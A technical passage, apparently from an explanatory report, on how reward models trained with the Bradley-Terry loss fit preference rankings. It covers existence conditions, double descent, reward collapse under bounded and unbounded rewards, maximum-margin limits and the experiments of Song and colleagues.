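Song and colleagues give a simpler condition: the head can fit any rankings if d, the number of features, is at least the number of prompts times n, the number of responses per prompt. InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts, with four to nine responses each, would need between 132,000 and 297,000 features. The condition is sufficient but stricter than fitting the order requires, since n responses have only n − 1 independent differences.

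Fitting every possible ranking also requires linearly independent feature vectors, which a large feature dimension d does not guarantee. If response B's feature vector is the average of A's and C's, a linear head always gives B a reward between theirs, so it cannot rank B first or last.

Song and colleagues pass w · φ through a sigmoid to keep the reward between 0 and 1. With the log-sigmoid utility, the best rewards include exact zeros and ones, which a sigmoid never reaches, so the head can approach the best objective value but not attain it.

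The collapse theorem allows for this. If the objective summed over the whole dataset is within μnε²/2 of its maximum, the theorem guarantees that every training reward is within ε of its optimal value, apart from a constant for each prompt. Here n is the number of responses per prompt, and μ is a lower limit on the curvature of the utility function, about 0.197 for the log-sigmoid. With five responses per prompt and ε = 0.1, the permitted shortfall is only about 0.005 for all the prompts together.

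### Labels that no reward can fit

No reward model, whatever its size, can fit preference labels that form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The three reward gaps sum to zero, so they cannot all be positive, and a model can order at most two of the three pairs correctly. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when all three rewards are equal, which gives a loss of 0.693 on each comparison and orders none of the pairs.

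A pair labelled both ways is a cycle of length two. If two labelers judged every pair and agreed 72.6 per cent of the time, they would label the other 27.4 per cent of pairs both ways. A model can match only one of the two labels on each of those pairs, so it could order at most 86.3 per cent of the training comparisons correctly.

Many datasets rule out such conflicts by design. A prompt with one pair and one label cannot contain a cycle, and InstructGPT's labelers used a drag-and-drop interface that produced consistent rankings. A large enough network can fit every ranking in such data, even if people disagree about which response in a pair is better.

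Matching the true preference probabilities is a stricter requirement than fitting every ranking. Pukdee and colleagues prove that some set of rewards can do it whenever the preferred and rejected responses come independently from two separate sources, given the prompt. A developer can arrange this by taking preferred responses from a good generator and rejected ones from a bad generator. The matching reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of the good generator's probability of producing the response to the bad generator's. This reward measures which generator a response resembles, so it measures quality only if the generators differ in nothing else.

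### When the best rewards are finite

Even when a fit exists, there may be no finite rewards that minimise the loss. Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and Lester Ford in 1957 studied when a Bradley-Terry model has a finite solution, using sports teams or chess players rather than responses. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, states Ford's condition in two equivalent forms. The first is that each group must have at least one win over the other, however the items are split into two groups. The second is that a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other item.

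A strict ranking always violates this condition. If the top response forms one group and the rest form the other, the second group has no wins over the first. Raising the top response's reward then lowers the loss, however high that reward already is. The same argument applies to a split after the second or third response, so every gap in the ranking grows without limit.

Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, sort datasets into three cases, which these examples with four responses illustrate:

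| Case | Example | Rewards that minimise the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Complete separation | A strict ranking A, B, C, D | Every gap is infinite |
| Quasi-complete separation | A beats B, C and D, which form a cycle | A is infinitely far above the rest, and B, C and D are equal |
| Overlap | A chain of wins leads from each response to every other | Every gap is finite |

Order fitting is possible only with complete separation. If one chain of wins leads from A to B and another leads from B to A, the labels form a cycle. These labels keep the rewards finite, but they also prevent order fitting.

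Repeated judgements can supply those labels, but it takes many of them. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) uses a sufficient condition that the compared pairs link all the items and that each item in a compared pair beats the other at least once. For five responses whose true rewards span a range of 2, its bound guarantees a 96 per cent probability of meeting this condition if people judge every pair 50 times.

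Linear heads follow the same pattern. With fewer comparisons than the threshold that Candès and Sur calculated, minimising the loss drives the weights w towards infinity, but with more, the best w is finite and leaves some training comparisons in the wrong order.

### Full networks

When training adjusts the whole network, the features change along with the head, and no formula like Cover's gives the threshold. The best-known evidence on what large networks can fit comes from image classification. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on an image dataset with randomly assigned labels. Training error reached zero, while test error was no better than chance. Convolutional networks also reached zero training error when the images were replaced with random noise.

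Networks that can fit almost any labels, even random ones, still do well on new images when the labels are real. This ruled out one explanation of why they do well, which was that they could express only simple rules. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that if this were true, training error on random labels would have been high.

A reward model with similar flexibility should be able to fit any consistent rankings after enough passes, except between responses with identical text. The evidence on reward models themselves is less direct. The drops in training loss after each epoch on PRISM suggest progress towards a fit. Song and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model for ten epochs on 128 prompts with five responses each, but their plots sort the responses by reward, so they do not show whether the model's order matches the labels.

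A low training loss doesn't prove order fitting either. A comparison in the wrong order has a loss of at least 0.693, so with an average loss of 0.05, up to 7 per cent of comparisons could still be in the wrong order. The loss guarantees order fitting only when its total over the dataset is below 0.693, which for 10,000 comparisons means an average below about 0.00007. Developers can check for order fitting directly by measuring training accuracy.

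*Mind the Gap* describes a case in which the loss is close to its minimum but the order is still wrong. If two responses are nearly identical and the reward cannot change quickly with the text, every available model gives them nearly the same reward. Suppose the largest possible gap between the two rewards is 0.01. The lowest achievable loss is then barely below the loss for a tie, and a model that gets the order slightly wrong has a loss barely above it. This argument requires a limit on how quickly the reward can change. A linear head with unrestricted weights has no such limit and can magnify any nonzero difference in its inputs.

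### Double descent around the fitting threshold

In many kinds of model, test error first falls as the model grows, then rises to a peak where the model can only just fit the training data, and then falls again. This is called double descent. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) demonstrates it in a linear model as well as in a deep one.

The same peak can appear when the model stays fixed and the dataset grows, so that more data makes the model worse. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, works through a simple case. The model predicts a number from d features, the training targets contain noise with variance σ², and gradient descent starts from zero weights. If the true weights have length 1, the expected error beyond the unavoidable noise is approximately

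(1 − n/d) + σ² n/(d − n) when n < d, and σ² d/(n − d) when n > d,

where n is the number of training examples. With d = 1,000 and σ = 0.1, this gives:

| Training examples | Excess test error |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.19 |
| 990 | 1.00 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 |

Adding 90 examples to a set of 900 makes the error five times larger. When the number of examples, n, is far below the number of features, d, many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and gradient descent finds the one with the smallest weights. As n approaches d, the range of exact fits narrows, and at n = d only one remains. By then each new example is almost a combination of the earlier ones, with only a small component in a new direction. Fitting the example's noise through that component takes very large weights, which make predictions on other inputs worse. Beyond n = d, an exact fit is no longer possible,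 and the model averages out the noise.

Comparisons are closer to classification, where the threshold is different and the evidence is more mixed. In *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019), Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis compared training sets of d/3, 2d/3 and d examples while varying how many of the d features the classifier used. Under one assumption about how informative the features are, more examples helped at every model size. Under another, a classifier with about 0.4d features had its lowest test error with the smallest training set and its highest with the largest.

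Deep networks can behave in the same way. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found settings in which quadrupling the training data increased test error. They explain this with effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. Using a larger network or training for more epochs raises this number. Test error can rise when the number is close to the size of the dataset, so adding data can hurt a network that easily fitted the smaller dataset. According to OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the same work, label noise and the choice of optimiser also shift the point at which a network can just fit its training data, and the peak in test error shifts with it. Deep networks still lack a full theory, although *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports rigorous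 results for linear and kernel models.

Reward models combine noisy labels with networks that can fit them, which could produce a double descent peak. However, no published study appears to have tested reward models for double descent, and the usual single-epoch curves would probably not show it. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, and suggests early stopping as one possible reason. Regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, can also remove the peak.

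A proper test would require training one architecture for many epochs at a range of dataset sizes and measuring accuracy on both the training data and held-out prompts. Starting with a linear head on fixed features would take the least compute. At a width of 4,096 and with one pair per prompt, any peak in held-out error should lie around 8,000 to 12,000 comparisons. Rankings would shift the peak because their comparisons are partly redundant, and *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) shows for linear regression that redundant examples move the threshold.

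## The reward values that exact fitting produces

A ranking gives only the order of the responses, but a reward model must assign each one a number. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, exactly fitting the objective determines these numbers, and Song and colleagues show that they are the same for every prompt with the same number of responses. If rewards are unbounded, as they usually are in practice, there is no best set of rewards, and the result depends on how training proceeds. Both findings describe an exact optimum or the limit of endless passes over the data, not a single epoch.

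### Why every prompt gets the same rewards

Take one prompt with n responses, numbered from best to worst, and call their rewards r_1 to r_n. This prompt contributes to the training objective the sum

S(r) = Σ U(r_i − r_j), over all pairs in which i ranks above j.

The objective for the whole dataset adds up one such sum per prompt. Each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, so no term contains rewards from two prompts. The sums are connected only through the network parameters they share, but the overparameterised network that Song and colleagues assume can still maximise each sum separately.

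The sum S contains n rewards and the function U, but nothing about the text of the prompt or the responses. The maximisation problem is therefore the same for any two prompts with eight ranked responses each. If the problem has only one solution, both prompts get the same eight rewards, an outcome called reward collapse. The prompts then differ only in which response gets which reward.

The solution is unique if U is strictly increasing and strictly concave, which means that each further widening of a gap adds less utility than the one before. Any solution gives the top response a reward of 1, because raising the top reward only widens gaps. The gaps then determine the other rewards, so two different solutions would differ in at least one gap. By concavity, their average would have a higher S than either, which is impossible because both already maximize S. The solution is also symmetric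 around one half, because replacing each r_i with 1 − r_(n+1−i) produces the same collection of gaps. This mirror image is therefore also a solution, and since the solution is unique, the two must be the same.

Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of New Zealand and has four right and four wrong answers, while another asks for a short story and has eight stories of gradually declining quality. Ideally, the rewards would form two clusters for the first prompt and spread evenly for the second. But a strict ranking of eight responses always yields the same 28 comparisons between positions, so the labels do not distinguish the two cases, and a larger network or more training would not help. Song and colleagues propose choosing a different U for different kinds of prompt, which adds the missing information by hand.

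For datasets with one pair per prompt, collapse is trivial: every preferred response gets 1 and every rejected response gets 0.

### Worked examples

Raising the reward of response k narrows its gaps to the responses above it and widens its gaps to those below. At the optimum, any reward strictly between 0 and 1 balances the two effects:

Σ U'(r_i − r_k) over responses i above k = Σ U'(r_k − r_j) over responses j below k.

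If the right-hand side is still at least as large when r_k reaches 1, the reward stays at 1.

With three responses, symmetry settles the answer. The rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0 for every strictly increasing and strictly concave U.

With four responses and U(z) = log σ(z), this rule gives the rewards (1, 1, 0, 0) from the first section, so the second response ties with the first.

With U(z) = log σ(4z), the four rewards have the form (1, a, 1 − a, 0), and the balance condition becomes

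σ(−4(1 − a)) = σ(−4(2a − 1)) + σ(−4a).

At a = 0.70 the left side is 0.231 and the right side is 0.168 + 0.057 = 0.225, so the solution is very close to 0.70. The best rewards are about (1, 0.70, 0.30, 0).

For eight responses and the same utility, the best rewards are about (1, 1, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0, 0). For the fourth response, at 0.60, the downward and upward slopes are nearly equal, at 0.646 and 0.644 after dividing both by 4. For the second response, at 1, the upward slope of 0.636 is larger than the downward slope of 0.5, so this response stays tied with the first.

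Using log σ(4z) on rewards between 0 and 1 is the same as using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on rewards between 0 and 4. Without the factor of 4, eight responses would get rewards of about (1, 1, 1, 0.76, 0.24, 0, 0, 0). Between 0 and 1, the slope of the log-sigmoid only falls from 0.5 to 0.27, so widening a large gap reduces the loss more than half as much as widening a small one, and the optimum sends most responses to the ends. Between 0 and 4, the slope falls from 0.5 to 0.018, so widening a large gap reduces the loss very little, and the optimum separates close responses instead. As the range grows further, the narrowest gap dominates the loss and the rewards approach even spacing, which for four responses is (1, 0.67, 0.33, 0) after rescaling.

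### Long rankings

As the number of responses grows, the set of best rewards approaches a fixed distribution. Song and colleagues prove that for U(z) = z^γ, with γ between 0 and 1, the limit is Beta((1−γ)/2, (1−γ)/2). Its density is proportional to [x(1 − x)]^(−(1+γ)/2), which is highest near 0 and 1. For U(z) = −z^(−γ), with γ between 0 and 1, the limit is Beta((1+γ)/2, (1+γ)/2). This second family uses log z at γ = 0, and its limit is uniform at γ = 1.

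| Utility U(z) | Best rewards for four responses | Limit for many responses | Share of rewards below 0.1 or above 0.9 in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| √z | 1, 0.82, 0.18, 0 | Beta(1/4, 1/4) | 62% |
| log z | 1, 0.72, 0.28, 0 | Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 41% |
| −1/z | 1, 0.68, 0.32, 0 | Uniform | 20% |
| log σ(z) | 1, 1, 0, 0 | At least 35% exactly at each end | At least 70% |
| log σ(4z) | 1, 0.70, 0.30, 0 | At least 3.5% exactly at each end | At least 7% |

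Maximising the sum of −1/z places the rewards where repelling electrons would settle on a line segment, because two equal charges have an energy proportional to one over the distance between them. Song and colleagues trace this one-dimensional version of the Thomson problem back to Maxwell. With many electrons, the spacing becomes uniform.

Electrons never sit on top of each other, but rewards under the log-sigmoid do. The first three utilities in the table have an infinite slope at zero, so separating a tie always pays. The log-sigmoid has a finite slope there. Response k has k − 1 responses above it, each contributing a downward slope of at most U'(0), and n − k below it, each contributing an upward slope of at least U'(1). Whenever (n − k)U'(1) is at least (k − 1)U'(0), the reward of response k is therefore 1. In the limit, this holds for a share of at least

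U'(1) / (U'(0) + U'(1))

of the responses, and by symmetry the same share has a reward of 0. The bound can be far too low. It guarantees 3.5 per cent at each end for log σ(4z), but in the example with eight responses, a quarter of them are at each end.

### How near to the optimum training must come

A real network only approaches the maximum. The approximate collapse theorem, from the 2025 revision of the paper by Song and colleagues, guarantees that every reward is within ε of its collapsed value if the dataset's total shortfall from the maximum is at most μnε²/2.

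The theorem follows from strong concavity, which means that U(z) stays concave even after adding μz²/2. Adding this term for every pair shows that

S(r) + (μ/2) Σ (r_i − r_j)²

is concave too. The squared gaps sum to n times the squared distances of the rewards from their average. S therefore has a curvature of at least nμ in every direction except the one that shifts all rewards equally, and a prompt's shortfall from its maximum satisfies

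shortfall ≥ (nμ/2) D².

Here D² is the sum of squared differences between the n rewards and their collapsed values, after removing the constant shift.

No prompt can have a negative shortfall, so if the total is at most μnε²/2, each prompt's shortfall is also at most μnε²/2, and D is at most ε everywhere. This limit on the total does not grow with the dataset. In the earlier example with five responses per prompt and ε = 0.1, the limit was about 0.0049, so with 10,000 prompts the average shortfall would have to be below 0.0000005.

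Averaging the inequality over prompts gives a more useful result:

average D² ≤ 2 × average shortfall / (nμ).

This bound does not depend on the number of prompts. If the average shortfall is 0.0049, the root-mean-square value of D is at most about 0.1. D could still be larger for a single prompt, because one prompt could account for much of the total shortfall. But if the average shortfall is 0.0005, at most about a tenth of the prompts can have D above 0.1.

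For five responses, the best rewards are (1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0), with an average loss of 0.4536 per comparison. A total shortfall of 0.0049 over the ten comparisons raises the average loss to 0.4541, so even the average version holds only if training ends within about 0.1 per cent of the lowest possible loss.

### Rewards without bounds

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the common form of the Bradley-Terry model as having unbounded scores, and most reward models use a linear head without a sigmoid. With unbounded scores, fitting a strict ranking drives every gap between scores towards infinity, as the previous section showed.

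The gaps grow very slowly. Once a gap is large, the gradient on it has size about e^(−gap), so the gap increases roughly as the logarithm of the number of training steps. Reaching a gap of 10 takes about 148 times as many steps as reaching a gap of 5.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where this process leads for a linear model with fixed features. They prove that, with a small enough step size, the weights follow

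w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder that grows much more slowly.

The vector ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training comparison a gap of at least 1. Its direction is called the maximum-margin direction because, among weight vectors of the same length, the one pointing this way has the largest minimum gap across the training comparisons.

Gradient descent reaches this solution because a comparison's influence on the weights shrinks exponentially as its reward gap grows. A comparison with a gap of 5 has about 148 times the influence of one with a gap of 10. Eventually, nearly all of each update comes from the comparisons with the narrowest gaps, called support vectors, and the weights become a combination of their difference vectors. The initial weights stop mattering because their contribution stays fixed while the weights grow.

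The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the distance from the maximum-margin direction falls as 1/log t for almost every dataset, so a model can have a tiny training loss while the relative sizes of its gaps are still far from their limit. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network trained for 4,000 epochs to classify images. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the length of the final layer's weights doubled and the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. Validation error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent, but validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the network gave higher probabilities to its remaining wrong answers.

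### When the limit is even spacing

The maximum-margin limit also produces a form of collapse if responses share no features. Suppose the feature vectors of all training responses, across all prompts, are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. The shortest weight vector that produces a given set of rewards then has a squared length equal to the sum of the squared rewards. Finding ŵ means minimizing this sum while keeping every gap at 1 or more, which again splits into a separate problem for each prompt.

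Within a prompt, the rewards of neighbouring responses in the ranking must differ by exactly 1. Suppose one gap were wider. Then all the rewards above it could shift slightly together, up or down, without breaking a constraint, and so could all the rewards below it. At the minimum, no such shift can reduce the sum of squares, so the rewards in each group must average 0. This is impossible, because every reward above the gap is higher than every reward below it.

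The rewards are therefore proportional to 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 for four responses, and to 4, 3, 2 and so on down to −4 for nine. Neighbouring rewards are the same distance apart for every prompt, regardless of its content or number of responses. If the weights start at zero and each step uses the whole dataset, prompts with equally long rankings have identical sets of rewards throughout training, because each reward changes only in response to gaps between rewards for its own prompt.

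If the lengths are unequal, the averages in the argument become weighted averages, but the gaps between neighbouring rewards still equal 1 in the limit. The lengths do affect how the rewards approach that limit.

The spacing is not quite even at any realistic stage of training. Soudry and colleagues give a formula for the constant that adds to each support vector's growing gap. For four responses with perpendicular features of length 1, the formula gives two outer gaps that are wider than the middle one by log(4/3), or 0.29. For nine responses, the outermost gaps are 0.92 wider than the central ones. These differences stay constant while the gaps grow, so they eventually become negligible relative to the gaps. However, the four-response gaps must reach about 29 to be within 1 per cent of each other, which takes trillions of steps at a learning rate of 1.

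### Shared features

Real responses do share features, and this breaks the uniformity. Consider two prompts with one pair each. One feature, perhaps a measure of factual correctness, separates both pairs. The responses in pair A differ by 1 on this feature and those in pair B by 3. Each pair also differs by 1 on a private feature that plays no role in the other pair. The maximum-margin gaps depend on which of these features the head can use:

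| Available features | Gap for pair A | Gap for pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Private features only | 1 | 1 |
| Shared and private features | 1 | 1.5 |
| Shared feature only | 1 | 3 |

In the middle case, the shortest weight vector that fits pair A puts 0.5 on the shared feature and 0.5 on A's private one. These weights give pair B a gap of 1.5, so B does not affect the limit.

With shared features, the rewards for a right-or-wrong question can form two clusters while those for a short story spread out evenly, provided the features follow that pattern. This spacing comes from the pretrained language model and from comparisons on other prompts, since the ranking for the prompt itself provides only the order of the responses.

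*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) provides evidence that preference data are far from the case without sharing. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the same log-sigmoid loss, and the change in a response's log-probability serves as the reward. Sasaki and Sato treat the network as linear in small parameter changes so that the maximum-margin theorem applies. If 100 pairs had perpendicular difference vectors of equal length, all 100 would be support vectors. For 100 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, their bound allows at most 14 support vectors in the smallest version of GPT-2 and 11 in the next size up. The other pairs would normally end up with wider reward gaps than the support vectors.

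They also tracked how much each of 1,000 pairs contributed to training. After one epoch, the top tenth of pairs accounted for about 11 per cent of the total, close to the 10 per cent that an equal split would give. For GPT-2, their share rose to between 40 and 44 per cent after 1,000 epochs. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, reached 44 and 52 per cent after only three epochs on UltraFeedback. Contributions after one epoch are therefore a poor guide to which pairs will shape the limit. The concentration is weaker evidence of shared features than the bound is, because pairs that differ only in feature distance would also contribute unequally.

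Those distances vary a lot between tasks. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) measured how far apart the preferred and rejected responses are in a reward model's final-layer features. On RewardBench, reasoning pairs were the closest, often because a correct solution and a flawed one share most of their text, while safety and chat pairs were much further apart. For the linear head, the size of an update is the prediction error multiplied by this distance, so close pairs get smaller updates than distant pairs with the same prediction error.

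The effect of distance on the reward gaps can last a long time. For a pair that shares no features with the others, gradient descent gives a gap of roughly log t plus twice the logarithm of the distance between the two responses, where t is training time. If the responses in one pair are a third as far apart as those in another, its gap lags by 2 log 3, or about 2.2. This lag eventually becomes negligible next to log t in theory, but in practice reward gaps of a few units may reflect how differently the network represents two texts as much as how strongly people prefer one of them.

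### Other optimisers, losses and deeper networks

The maximum-margin result depends on the training algorithm. Soudry and colleagues found in experiments that momentum and random batches did not change the limit, but Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, converged to a different direction on the same data. Song and colleagues trained their reward models with Adam, as is common for large networks, so the exact spacing derived for gradient descent may not apply.

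The reward values also depend on the utility function. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that gradient descent reaches the maximum-margin direction for a large family of losses that fall faster than any power of the gap, including the Bradley-Terry loss. It does not reach that direction under losses with heavier tails, such as the one given by the utility −1/z. With four responses and perpendicular features of equal length, gradient descent with very small steps under −1/z leaves the middle gap about 7 per cent narrower than the outer ones, however long training lasts.

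For networks in which every layer learns, *Position* (2026) cites Lyu and Li's extension of the theorem to homogeneous networks. In a homogeneous network, multiplying all parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Lyu and Li also saw margins keep growing after exact fitting in small image classifiers. Transformers are not exactly homogeneous. Even where the theorem holds, it concerns the length of the whole parameter vector, and the features can change along with the head, so it does not imply evenly spaced rewards.

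### Noisy comparisons

Everything so far treats each ranking as certain. Disagreement changes the optimum, because how often B beats A shows how close the two responses are. The 2023 version of the paper by Song and colleagues gives each response an underlying score θ_i and assumes that people prefer i to j with probability σ(θ_i − θ_j). The objective then weights each possible outcome by its probability:

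S(r) = Σ σ(θ_i − θ_j) U(r_i − r_j), over all ordered pairs.

Every pair now appears in both directions. For the log-sigmoid U(z) = log σ(4z), the sum of a pair's two terms is largest when 4(r_i − r_j) equals θ_i − θ_j. Setting each reward to θ_i/4, plus a constant, achieves this for every pair, as long as the scores span no more than 4.

Suppose four short stories have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, while four factual answers have scores of 3, 2.9, 0.1 and 0. Up to an added constant, the optimal rewards are 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 for the stories, and 0.75, 0.725, 0.025 and 0 for the answers. With one strict ranking per prompt, both sets would get 1, 0.70, 0.30 and 0. The difference comes from labels such as those for the top two answers, where people would prefer the higher-scoring answer 52.5 per cent of the time.

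For any increasing and strongly concave U, Song and colleagues prove that the optimal rewards keep the order of the underlying scores, and that

|r_i − r_j| ≤ C √|θ_i − θ_j|,

where C grows with the spread of the scores and shrinks with the curvature of U. Responses with nearly equal scores must therefore get nearly equal rewards. The guarantee works in one direction only, since responses with very different scores could also get similar rewards. It is also loose. For the log-sigmoid and scores between −1 and 1, once a constant makes U non-negative, as the proof requires, the published bound says nothing unless two scores differ by less than about 0.013.

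The concavity condition is necessary. With U(z) = z, the objective is linear in each reward, so a response that wins more than half its comparisons on average gets a reward of 1 and one that wins less than half gets 0, however small the margin.

The result also assumes that the objective contains the true preference probabilities, but a dataset with one ranking per prompt has only one outcome for each pair. A network flexible enough to fit each outcome separately still produces the collapsed values, even if the ranking was partly due to chance.

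Unbounded rewards also converge to the true rewards, up to a constant, under the conditions that Sun and colleagues set for predicted probabilities to converge. Convergence is harder to guarantee for pairs with lopsided preferences, because small errors in probability become large errors in reward. Predicting 70.5 per cent instead of 70 changes the reward gap by 0.02, but predicting 99.8 per cent instead of 99.3 changes it by 1.3. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses with fairly similar rewards.

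All of this holds only if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry rule. For example, suppose a judge sees two candidate outcomes and picks the one closer to what actually happened. The possible outcomes are 0, 1 and 2, but the true outcome is 0 half the time and 2 the other half. When the judge compares 0 with 1, outcome 0 wins if the truth is 0, and outcome 1 wins if the truth is 2. Every other pair also splits evenly, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three outcomes equal scores. If these scores are read as probabilities, they assign one third to outcome 1, which never occurs.

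Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, produced this effect in a trained model. They started with a language model that accurately predicted the probabilities of 12 outcomes of a simulated robot arm pushing a cube, and trained it on comparisons from a judge like the one above until its held-out loss levelled off. Training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the simulation under the given conditions. At the optimum of the loss, which they calculated before training, an average of 37.9 points were on these outcomes, so more comparisons would not have solved the problem. When they kept the same comparisons but replaced the Bradley-Terry loss with one based on the judge's actual rule, at most 1.4 points ended up on such outcomes.

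## Reward collapse in experiments, on training and held-out prompts

The collapse theorem describes the best possible rewards on training prompts. It does not show whether a real training run comes close to them, and it does not cover new prompts. Song and colleagues ran two experiments that bear on these questions. In the first, they trained a network for ten passes over a small set of rankings from the internet. In the second, they trained a network for about one pass over a much larger set of rankings that followed a simple rule.

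### Ten passes over StackExchange rankings

In the first experiment, Song and colleagues trained GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open language model with 1.3 billion parameters, for ten epochs on 128 StackExchange prompts. Each prompt had five ranked responses, which gives 1,280 pairwise comparisons in total. The network is more than large enough for order fitting on this little data. Its last layer has 2,048 features, and a linear head needs at most 128 × 5 = 640 features to fit any rankings of these responses, provided their feature vectors are linearly independent.

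As training went on, the reward distributions of different prompts grew more alike, which Song and colleagues present as reward collapse. They do not say whether their plots show training or held-out prompts. Training prompts are more likely, and in that case the result illustrates the theorem. The result would be more surprising for held-out prompts, because a network trained on only 128 prompts would have given the same spread of rewards to responses it had never seen.

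The paper also doesn't specify whether the rewards in this run were bounded. With bounds, the log-sigmoid would produce rewards of 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, while unbounded rewards can approach even spacing. Similar-looking curves for different prompts could therefore arise with or without bounds.

The plots sort the responses by reward, which also makes prompts look more alike than they are. Any five numbers in descending order form a falling curve. Five random draws from a standard normal distribution, once sorted, average 1.16, 0.50, 0, −0.50 and −1.16. Evidence of collapse therefore has to come from how little the individual curves differ, and comparing them with sorted random rewards would show how much of their similarity is due to sorting.

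### One pass over answers ranked by length

Human rankings are noisy, so for the second experiment Song and colleagues built a dataset with no noise. They took questions from LongForm, a collection of questions with long answers, and cut each answer off at eight different lengths. They then ranked the versions by word count alone, with longer ones higher.

Each question was randomly labelled as open-ended or closed. The eight responses to an open-ended question had lengths spread almost evenly between 10 and 80 words, while those to a closed question clustered around 30 or 60 words. A sentence added to the prompt indicated which kind of question it was. The training set had 8,192 questions, which makes 229,376 comparisons, and the test set had 16. The reward model was DeBERTa V3, a network that encodes text, and its rewards lay between 0 and 1.

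The best rewards for eight strictly ranked responses depend on the utility function U:

| Utility U(z) | Best rewards for eight responses |
|---|---|
| z | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| log z | 1, 0.94, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0.06, 0 |
| log σ(4z) | 1, 1, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0, 0 |
| −1/z | 1, 0.88, 0.73, 0.58, 0.42, 0.27, 0.12, 0 |

The first row can be derived by counting. In the sum of all 28 reward gaps, the top response's reward appears seven times with a plus sign, and the second's appears six times with a plus and once with a minus. The net weights of the eight rewards are therefore 7, 5, 3, 1, −1, −3, −5 and −7. The sum is largest when rewards with positive weights are as high as possible and those with negative weights are as low as possible, so the top four responses get the highest reward and the bottom four get the lowest.

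Two of these functions, log z and −1/z, must be modified before a network can train on them. Early in training, many pairs are in the wrong order, so their gaps are negative. For negative gaps, log z is undefined and −1/z is positive, which would give a wrongly ordered pair a higher utility than a correctly ordered one. Song and colleagues therefore extended some of the functions continuously or rescaled them.

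On the test questions, each fixed utility produced the same shape of reward distribution for both kinds of question. U = z gave two clusters, and −1/z gave a nearly uniform spread. The log-sigmoid gave curves with flat ends, where the top two responses tied near 1 and the bottom two tied near 0. This matches the theory, which predicts two tied responses at each end for log σ(4z) and three for log σ(z).

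Response lengths were distributed differently for open-ended and closed questions, but the rewards did not reflect this difference. For a closed question, responses of 29 and 31 words are almost the same length, yet under −1/z the network gave them rewards about as far apart as those for responses of 20 and 30 words to an open-ended question. Song and colleagues illustrate this failure with the examples of a short story and the capital of New Zealand, although their test used neither stories nor facts.

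### Collapse that generalises

The theorem cannot explain the test results, because it applies only to training prompts. Memorisation cannot explain them either, since the network had never seen the test questions and had seen most training questions only once.

More likely, the network learned the ranking rule. A reward model scores each response separately from the other seven, so on a new question it has to estimate a response's position in the ranking from the response itself. Here the response's length makes that easy. For an open-ended question, a 10-word response is almost certainly last and an 80-word response almost certainly first. For a closed question, the ranks are packed into narrow bands around 30 and 60 words, so the curve has to be steep inside the bands and flat between them. The sentence in the prompt indicates which curve to use.

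Once the network has learned both curves, it gives responses to new questions the same rewards as responses to training questions, as long as their lengths are typical for that kind of question. If all eight responses to a new open-ended question had between 30 and 40 words, the curve for open-ended questions would give them similar rewards, and the collapse would disappear. Song and colleagues drew the test lengths the same way as the training lengths, so they did not test this case.

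Collapse can therefore arise in two ways. Memorised collapse occurs when a network fits each training ranking separately. It requires enough capacity and repeated passes, can happen even if the rankings are partly random, and is not evidence of collapse on new prompts. Generalised collapse occurs when a network learns a rule that predicts a response's rank from its text. It appears on held-out prompts too, and one pass is enough if the rule is simple. The network need not be overparameterised, because a small network that computes word count would also collapse.

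Training on more prompts makes memorised collapse harder to reach, since the network has more rankings to fit. It also helps the network learn the rule better, which makes generalised collapse more exact.

### What noisy human rankings would do

Neither experiment clearly tests for reward collapse on held-out prompts with human rankings. The StackExchange experiment uses human rankings, but the plotted prompts may all come from the training set. The length experiment includes held-out prompts, but it ranks responses by word count, so a 61-word response always ranks above a 60-word one.

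That certainty removes the disagreement that would otherwise keep the rewards of nearly equal answers close together. The true preference probability is 1 for every pair, so even a perfect fit to these probabilities does not require the reward for a 31-word response to be closer to the reward for a 29-word response than to that for a 60-word one. The collapse on the test questions is therefore the expected result of learning this dataset's preferences correctly.

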